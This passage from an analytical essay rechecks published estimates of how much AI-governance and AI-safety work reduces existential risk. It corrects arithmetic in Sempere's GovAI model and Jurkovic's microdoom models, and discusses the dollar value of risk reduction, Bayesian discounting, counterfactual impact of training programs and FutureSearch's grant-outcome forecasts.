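| AGI arrives before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9.0% |
| It happens in Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25% |
| DeepMind builds it | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89% |
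| GovAI's effect on the chance that it goes well | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points |
| **Result** | **16.2 basis points** | | **5.2 basis points** |

The model treats the four quantities as independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. That product is 0.090 × 0.25 × 0.89 × 0.026 ≈ 0.00052, which is 0.052 percentage points, or 5.2 basis points.

Sempere reported 0.52%, or 52 basis points, so he probably misplaced a decimal point. A few lines later he gave 0.72% instead, without explanation, and used it to put a dollar value on GovAI. The 0.72% may be left over from an earlier run. All three figures (8.1, 52 and 72) were still in the copy on his website in April 2026.

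He noticed that 52 was about six times his first estimate, and said a difference of around one order of magnitude shouldn't be particularly surprising. That may be true, but expecting differences this large makes a tenfold error hard to spot. With the arithmetic corrected, the second estimate is about a third of the first. Most of the drop comes from the estimate of GovAI's effect, which averages 2.6 points instead of 5. He changed his mind about this input while writing the range, according to a note in the code.

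The median is about 1.1 basis points, and the 90% interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 21. The average, 5.2, is nearly five times the median, again because of a long right tail. Most draws have at least one small factor, which makes the product small, but in a few draws all the factors are large. About four draws in five fall below the average, and the top 5% account for about half of it.

One commenter on the post preferred single numbers, in part because a probability distribution over a probability is hard to interpret. Sempere replied that distributions make it easier to test which inputs matter and can change the final estimate. Single numbers are enough for a donor who cares only about expected value, as long as they are the averages of the four inputs. But people asked for a single guess often give something near the middle of their range, and the middles of these ranges multiply to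 1.1 basis points, less than half of the expected value.

### The price of a basis point

To judge whether GovAI was a good buy, Sempere needed a dollar value for a basis point. He took it from Linch Zhang, who had asked the EA Forum in November 2021 how much the effective altruism movement should be willing to pay for one. Sempere summarized Zhang's answer as $100 million to $1 billion. At those prices, 72 basis points are worth $7.2 billion to $72 billion, and the corrected 5.2 about $0.5 billion to $5 billion.

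Zhang was more cautious. He was comfortable paying about $100 million if the estimate of risk reduction was solid, and leaned toward paying $300 million if the grant was urgent. At $1 billion, the top of Sempere's range, he leaned weakly against funding the work yet, though he favored research and seed money.

Zhang started from an intervention that he declined to name. Over the previous few years, people had come to see it as worth funding without learning anything very important about it. He worked backward from that change of opinion to a price, then adjusted it for his own possible bias in favor of the intervention and for how much money he expected longtermists to have in the future. A friend of his divided all the money available to effective altruists by the remaining existential risk, adjusted for the difference between marginal and average spending, and got similar but slightly lower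 figures. For example, dividing $50 billion by a one-in-six risk gives $30 million per basis point before any adjustment.

Other answers varied widely. One person started at $50 million, then lowered it to $25 million after considering how much money they would be willing to take away from good longtermist projects in exchange for a basis point. Another said $1 billion. An interview with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy implied $20 billion, which puzzled Zhang. A commenter explained that her figure came from a program for responding faster to new pathogens, which Open Philanthropy had studied as a conservative case that could use a lot of money.

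On September 21, 2022, the month Sempere's post appeared, Zhang added a note calling his figures "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust". He worried that too much later work would depend on them. He also now saw more reasons to think his price was too low than too high, and a higher price would make GovAI look better.

### A verdict that survives almost any error

Sempere concluded that GovAI seemed like "an outstanding opportunity, conditional on that estimate being correct". In fact the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing the verdict. At $100 million per basis point, the $429,770 grant from 2018 pays for itself if it buys 0.0043 basis points:

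0.00000043 ÷ 0.0324 ≈ 0.000013, or about 0.0013 percentage points.

In the scenario where DeepMind builds AGI in Britain before 2030, GovAI would have to raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 50.0013%. Sempere assumed a rise nearly 4,000 times as large.

Comparing the five points with the 2018 grant favors GovAI, because the grant covered only a small part of what GovAI has spent over the years, while the five points cover everything it does. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly double its 2024 expenses, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). To justify spending that much in a year, GovAI would need to add about 0.037 points in the same scenario, which is still less than a hundredth of the five points.

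So the verdict depends almost entirely on whether GovAI helps at all, which the model assumes. The range for GovAI's effect starts at 0.1 points, and a lognormal distribution can't produce zero or a negative number. Even a 90% chance of no effect would cut 5.2 basis points to 0.52, still worth $52 million at Zhang's lower price. Allowing for harm matters more. GovAI might, for example, lend credibility to a company that is moving too fast. If harm of the same size were as likely as benefit, the expected value would be zero. With a 51% chance of benefit and a 49% chance of harm, it would be about 0.1 basis points, or $10 million.

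Almost any inexpensive AI policy group would pass this test if the donor thought it slightly more likely to help than to hurt, so the test is nearly useless for choosing among such groups. To compare them, a donor needs to know the size of each group's effect, and for GovAI that is the input with the least evidence behind it.

### The missing route

Eli Lifland, the forecaster who had commented on the draft, thought the estimate was too optimistic. He also trusted it less than most rough calculations because it left out field-building, meaning the recruitment and training of people for AI governance. He expected most of GovAI's impact to come from this work, and thought GovAI did too. Sempere replied by quoting his own caveats about the five points, and maintained that the "handwavy estimate is still meaningful". Neither mentioned that the inputs multiply to 16.2 basis points.

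In his reply, Sempere addresses Lifland's complaint about optimism but not the one about field-building. A wide range for Dafoe's influence at DeepMind can't account for the value of training people who go to work elsewhere. Omitting that value makes the estimate too low, other things being equal, so the two complaints partly offset each other.

GovAI's own figures now allow a first step toward filling the gap. It hosted 81 fellows for three months each in 2025 (74 according to the director's letter in the same report), and about 60% of its alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. If that rate holds, 44 to 49 of the 2025 fellows will hold such jobs. Estimating how many would have entered the field without the fellowship is much harder. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, and people who can get through a selection that tight might well have entered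 the field anyway. If four in five would have, the fellowships added about nine or ten people. Someone would then have to estimate how much each of them reduces existential risk.

### When to spell out the pathway

Sempere thought both methods in his post led to the same conclusion about GovAI, but that the explicit model was "much more legible" because readers can see and challenge its parts. He had expected such estimates to require too many resources. By the end of the experiment, he believed people could meaningfully estimate basis points directly, "although at some expense", which was one reason he favored explicit models for important decisions.

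He recognized that GovAI was an unusually easy case because it had explained clearly how it expected to make a difference. Writing such an explanation could take too long for a small grant, though he hoped evaluators could reuse templates.

The mistakes in his model are decent evidence for his view, because anyone can find them with a calculator (8.1 should be 16.2) or by running the code (52 should be 5.2). Nobody can do the same for the judgment of the participant who gave GovAI 71 of 100 points. But legibility only helps if someone checks, and these errors were still in place more than three years later.

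### The inputs in late 2026

Because Sempere wrote down his inputs, readers can also compare them with later events. The 12% chance of AGI before 2030 now looks low. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that when Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026, he told staff he believed AGI was close.

The 30% for Britain looks much too high. According to Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs DeepMind, had moved to California within the past year, and oversight of Google's Gemini models moved with him. Google still calls London an important hub, but some staff there are leaving (*Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are also based in California.

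Together, these changes cut the corrected estimate of 16.2 basis points by more than half. With a 50% chance of AGI before 2030 and a 3% chance that it happens in Britain, the original calculation gives:

0.50 × 0.03 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.000675, or about 6.8 basis points.

The British step was a mistake from the start, though. Dafoe's influence at DeepMind doesn't depend on which country its engineers work in. The model also assigns GovAI no credit if DeepMind builds AGI in California, if another company builds it, or if it arrives after 2029.

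Dafoe is still at DeepMind, now as director of frontier safety and governance, according to GovAI's page *Allan Dafoe*. His influence there is harder to judge. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google planned to move a roughly 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs organization in early September 2026, and that some people at the company worried this would make the team less independent. The move may not affect Dafoe's own group.

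Meanwhile, GovAI has gained other routes to influence. Its researchers advise several leading AI companies on their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which risks a company will not accept. Its policy director was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models, which covers companies besides Google. GovAI also continues to run fellowships. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a British cohort that ran from January to April 2026.

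A better version of Sempere's model would leave out Britain and use the chance that Google DeepMind builds AGI first, wherever it does so. If that chance is 20% and the chance of AGI before 2030 is 50%, a five-percentage-point improvement is worth 50 basis points, close to the figure Sempere published by mistake. If GovAI's effect is half a percentage point, it is worth 5 basis points.

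## Microdooms averted per AI-safety researcher

GovAI's figures cover a whole institute, but someone choosing a career needs to know what one more person adds. Nikola Jurkovic estimated this in a 2023 forum post, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, which is not a QURI product. His three models, which he called "extremely naive and simple", assume that the existential risk from AI is above 20%. They gave 49, 10 and 286 microdooms averted per person.

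### Three models

The first model has diminishing returns. Risk falls with the logarithm of the number of people working on AI safety, so each doubling of the field helps equally. Jurkovic put the field at 350 people and supposed that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. One more person then adds about:

0.20 ÷ (350 × ln 100,000) = 0.20 ÷ (350 × 11.51) ≈ 0.00005

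That is just under 50 microdooms, which he gave as 49. Each doubling is worth 1.2 percentage points.

The second model is linear. Growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, so each of the 9,650 newcomers averts about 10 microdooms.

In the third, the existing 350 people are already cutting the risk by 10 percentage points, an average of 286 microdooms each. Jurkovic divided this total among them using a Pareto distribution in which 10% of the people account for 90% of the reduction. He reported a median of 31 microdooms and a 90th percentile of 269.

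Those percentiles don't fit his assumption that 10% of people do 90% of the good. In a Pareto distribution, a lower exponent means more inequality, and his assumption requires an exponent of about 1.05. With that exponent and a mean of 286, the median would be about 25 and the 90th percentile about 118. The percentiles he posted closely fit an exponent of 0.74, and a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less has no finite mean.

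Any particular group of 350 people still has an average. If they are spaced evenly along the posted curve, their total comes to about 10 points, but one person accounts for roughly a third of it. The discrepancy matters little for a typical researcher (31 against 25), but it more than doubles the figure for someone at the 90th percentile.

### The average researcher and the next one

The estimate of 286 microdooms is an average over everyone already in the field, while the estimates of 49 and 10 are marginal values. This explains most of the gap between the first and third models. Under the logarithmic formula, the first 350 people reduce risk by 10.2 percentage points, or 291 microdooms each, almost the same as the Pareto mean. The 351st person adds only a sixth of that, because the earlier people took the most valuable work. The marginal figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether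 to join.

All three results come from assuming a total reduction in risk and dividing it among a number of people. Halving the total halves the result. Jurkovic concluded that one more professional averts one microdoom "at the very least", since every model gave more than that. But he chose the totals, so their agreement is weak evidence. The logarithmic model falls below one microdoom if 100,000 people would cut the risk by less than 0.4 percentage points.

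Some well-informed people think the total risk is smaller than that. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 career calculator by a student at the University of Pennsylvania, cites a tournament in which forecasters with strong track records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Even if 100,000 people could eliminate that risk, the next person would avert only 0.94 microdooms.

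The field has also grown. A count from September 2025 found about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Changing only the headcount gives:

| Model | 350 people | 1,100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, one more person | 49 | 16 |
| Linear, one more person | 10 | 11 |
| Pareto, average person | 286 | 91 |

The linear figure goes up because the same 10 points are now shared among fewer newcomers, which is a good reason not to use that model. The estimate of 16 may still be too high, because the count covers organizations focused on AI safety, and a researcher at one university group said it missed many academics and Chinese institutes. The ideal size of the field matters much less. Raising it from 100,000 to 10 million, as one commenter suggested, lowers the original estimate only from 49 to about 35.

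### $40 million per microdoom

To convert microdooms to money, Jurkovic counted only people alive today. A one-in-a-million cut in the chance that 8 billion people die saves 8,000 lives on average. GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so saving 8,000 at that price would cost $40 million. At $40 million each, his 49 microdooms are worth about $2 billion, and the updated 16 about $640 million.

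The conversion assumes the catastrophe kills everyone. Existential risk also includes disasters that people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship, and preventing one of those saves fewer present lives. However, Jurkovic's figure also leaves out future generations.

Even so, $40 million is 4 to 40 times Zhang's price of $1 million to $10 million per microdoom. Jurkovic asked what it would cost to do as much good through health charities, while Zhang asked what a movement with limited money should pay when it may find cheaper ways to reduce risk.

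Neither figure measures what it costs to avert a microdoom. One commenter cited an older model of AI-safety spending that gave $16 to $12,000 per present life saved. Multiplying by 8,000 gives $128,000 to $96 million per microdoom. At the low end of that range, AI safety is about 300 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, and at the high end it is less than half as cost-effective.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

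Jurkovic argued that if GiveWell simply wanted to save as many lives as possible, its portfolio "would probably be entirely made up of AI safety orgs". He thought GiveWell limited itself to charities with very sound data or mainstream appeal. A commenter replied that he had misunderstood GiveWell's reasoning and quoted GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by co-founder Holden Karnofsky.

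Karnofsky argued for combining a rough estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have believed about such a project before seeing the estimate. He borrowed an example from a beer-rating site, which in effect gives each beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97, well below a beer with a hundred five-star reviews. Charity estimates can be adjusted in the same way. If their errors follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, so a very uncertain estimate gets little weight.

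The same formula works on logarithms, which suit microdooms better. Suppose a donor's prior for one career is 1 microdoom, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and Jurkovic's 49 has a standard deviation of two. In powers of ten, the prior is 0 with a weight of 1, and the estimate is 1.69 with a weight of 1/4:

(1 × 0 + 0.25 × 1.69) ÷ 1.25 = 0.34

10^0.34 ≈ 2.2 microdooms

The 2.2 is a median. The average is about 18, but the prior's average was already 14, so by either measure an estimate of 49 hardly changed the donor's mind. If the donor trusted the estimate as much as the prior, the median would be 7.

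Karnofsky's examples used ordinary bell curves, which discount large claims more heavily. If the error is as large as the estimate, the adjusted value falls as the claim grows, so a claim of 100 units ends up worth less than a claim of 10. On the logarithmic scale with a fixed spread, the adjusted value rises with the claim. Multiplying Jurkovic's estimate by 100, for example, would raise the donor's median from 2.2 to about 5.5. Someone who thinks the good done by different careers varies by orders of magnitude should therefore discount large estimates heavily but not dismiss them.

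The adjustment also doesn't favor bed nets by itself. A donor whose prior is 1 microdoom already thinks the career is worth $40 million. Another donor might base the prior on ordinary giving, where donating $12,500 a year for 40 years at $5,000 a life saves 100 lives, or 0.0125 microdooms. With the same spreads, the estimate of 49 microdooms raises the second donor's median to about 0.065 microdooms, or roughly 520 lives. The two donors' adjusted medians differ by a factor of more than 30, even though both use the same estimate.

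GiveWell acknowledged that priors are hard to justify formally and that it often isn't clear which projects to compare with. Evaluators of health charities at least have a record of programs they have examined closely, and in Karnofsky's experience, the closer they looked, the more unwarranted optimism they found. Nobody has such a record for attempts to prevent extinction. His warning about rough estimates applies strongly to microdooms, but donors can't use his formula to work out how much to lower the estimates.

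### Replaceable work and recurring danger

Other commenters pointed out that some research would have happened anyway. For example, a new hire may take a job that an equally good applicant would have filled. Unless that applicant finds different safety work, the workforce hasn't grown, and the logarithmic model's estimate falls from 49 microdooms to zero.

Another disagreement was over how long the dangerous period lasts. Microdooms measure total existential risk, so preventing a catastrophe this decade counts for less if another is likely to follow. If someone's work cuts this decade's risk by 10 microdooms and the danger then ends, all 10 count. But if humanity then faces a 5% risk in each of the next 49 decades, its chance of surviving them is 0.95^49, or about 8%, so the same work averts only about 0.8 microdooms in total.

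The commenter raised this in reply to a defense of the unit. The defense was that people disagree enormously about how many people will ever live, with guesses such as 10^20 and 10^40. People who differ that much can't agree on how many lives an organization saves, but they can still compare organizations in microdooms. This seems right for two projects aimed at the same danger over the same period, since any discount for later risks applies equally to both. It works less well for comparing AI safety with, for example, a project that would make society more resilient for centuries.

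### Other attempts

A web calculator from 2022 let users enter their beliefs about AGI, AI safety and their own effect on safety research. Its maker treated progress on AI and progress on safety as independent, and admitted this was a vast simplification. A commenter asked for a way to include work that backfires. Jurkovic's models also leave out such work, although readers raised the issue again in 2023.

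*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, used years of life. Its low estimate gave the field a 1% chance of reducing the risk by 1 percentage point, shared among 10,000 researchers. Its median estimate gave a 50% chance of a 5-point reduction, shared among 2,500. In microdooms:

- low: 0.01 × 0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01 microdooms each
- median: 0.50 × 0.05 ÷ 2,500 = 10 microdooms each

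The two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. Measured in years of life saved per year of work, they differ by a factor of about 24,000 (roughly 40 years versus a million), because the two scenarios also assume different career lengths, population growth and life expectancy. The author also tried an overestimate in which a growing population survives until the heat death of the universe, but gave up when the calculator failed. The microdoom avoids this problem, which supports the case for using it as a unit.

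Both figures are averages. When a reader asked whether most safety researchers work on existential risk, the author suggested that anyone who thought only 200 did worthwhile work could adjust the numbers. Dividing the median total by 200 gives 125 microdooms per researcher, an increase of more than twelvefold. However, someone who thinks most of the field does nothing worthwhile would presumably lower the total too.

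The Pennsylvania student's calculator in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* does estimate a marginal value. It valued one career at the equivalent of $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities, using a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe that it attributed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. A member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. The student had used Claude to find sources and couldn't say where the 0.75% came from. He or she added a correction in May 2026 but otherwise left the article unchanged. Using 25% instead multiplies the result by 33, to roughly $450 million.

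With the corrected risk, the calculator's returns are almost the same as Jurkovic's. Each doubling of research effort removes 5% of a 25% risk, or 1.25 points, against his 1.2. But a career comes to far less:

0.25 × 0.05 × log₂(1 + 1.7 ÷ 15,000) × 0.30 ≈ 0.0000006, or 0.6 microdooms

Jurkovic treated a newcomer as one more member of a field of 350. The student instead counted researcher-years, expecting AGI to end the newcomer's career after 3.6 years and assuming that beginners produce less than established researchers. The newcomer therefore adds 1.7 researcher-years to a total of 15,000. The 0.30 is a guess at the share of that work that nobody else would have done. Together, these choices make the student's result about 80 times smaller than Jurkovic's, without any disagreement over how dangerous AI is or how much a doubling helps.

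Readers again noted that the work might do harm, for example by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. The student proposed a 90% chance that a doubling cuts risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%, for an average cut of 8%, which would lower the estimate by only a fifth. The commenter thought it more important for newcomers to explain how past safety work had done harm and how they would avoid repeating it. That is probably better advice for an individual, because the chance of doing harm depends heavily on the work they choose.

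### Seventeen programs without a comparison group

Programs that train AI-safety researchers could improve the guess of 30% by checking how many of the applicants they rejected entered the field anyway. A 2026 audit of 17 such programs found that none had published a comparison of accepted and rejected applicants, and only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their claims. MATS was one of the more open programs. Of its surveyed alumni, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might well have entered the field without the program.

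The audit's author proposed using old application scores and public career records to compare applicants who just passed the cutoff with those who just missed it. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had reviewed the program in detail but hadn't published the reviews. He added that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster, so it doesn't need to be the only reason they enter it. He also opposed randomly assigning places because this could waste volunteer mentors' time, but that objection doesn't apply to a study of past applicants.

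A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, another training program, objected that the best three participants in a group of 15 often seem to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that a comparison at the cutoff doesn't measure the program's effect on them. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the program. Both points are plausible, and the published data aren't enough to determine which matters more. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment, which includes a response rate and a cost per outcome but no comparison group yet.

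A good study would show how many extra people a program brings into AI safety, and perhaps how much sooner they join. But it would not change the largest assumption, the total reduction in risk.

### Forecasts that someone can check

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, has tried predicting nearer-term results. In *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* (2026), its system estimated how 18 AI-safety proposals would fare with no donation, a partial donation and full funding. The 54 forecasts cost $57. Each is about whether outsiders will publicly act on a project's new work by the end of 2028, for example by citing it as a basis for action in two official policy documents.

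| Proposal | Amount sought | Chance with no donation | Chance with full funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (250 lawmakers listed as supporters) | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| GPAI Policy Lab (outside use of its work) | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% |
| AI Safety Camp (two projects adopted) | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
| Timaeus (two groups use its methods) | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |

The no-donation forecasts account for the possibility that other funders step in. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by a FutureSearch employee, explains why the system estimates what a donation would cause. Donors tend to fund projects that already look promising, so asking only how funded projects turn out would mislead. Even a donor who doesn't trust the percentages can use FutureSearch's finding that Timaeus had merged into a larger, well-funded nonprofit since making its proposal, which means another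 grant would change little.

The 18 forecasts add up to about 5.9 successes with no donations and 8.5 with full funding. The proposals seek $15.8 million in total, so each extra success would cost about $6 million. But the successes are not equally valuable, and FutureSearch warns against reading its table as a ranking. FutureSearch also offers no way to convert a lawmaker's signature into microdooms.

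By 2029 anyone will be able to see which outcomes happened, although 18 cases are too few for a precise test. The effect of a donation is harder to check, because nobody will see the same project both with and without the money. The forecasts also depend on the forecaster. When FutureSearch gave the GPAI Policy Lab question to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it estimated a 28% chance with no donation, compared with 11% from FutureSearch's own system. Claude Code had found that the lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel advising on the EU's AI law, a fact FutureSearch's system had missed. The 17-point difference is larger than the 16 points FutureSearch expects the full $2.47 million to add.
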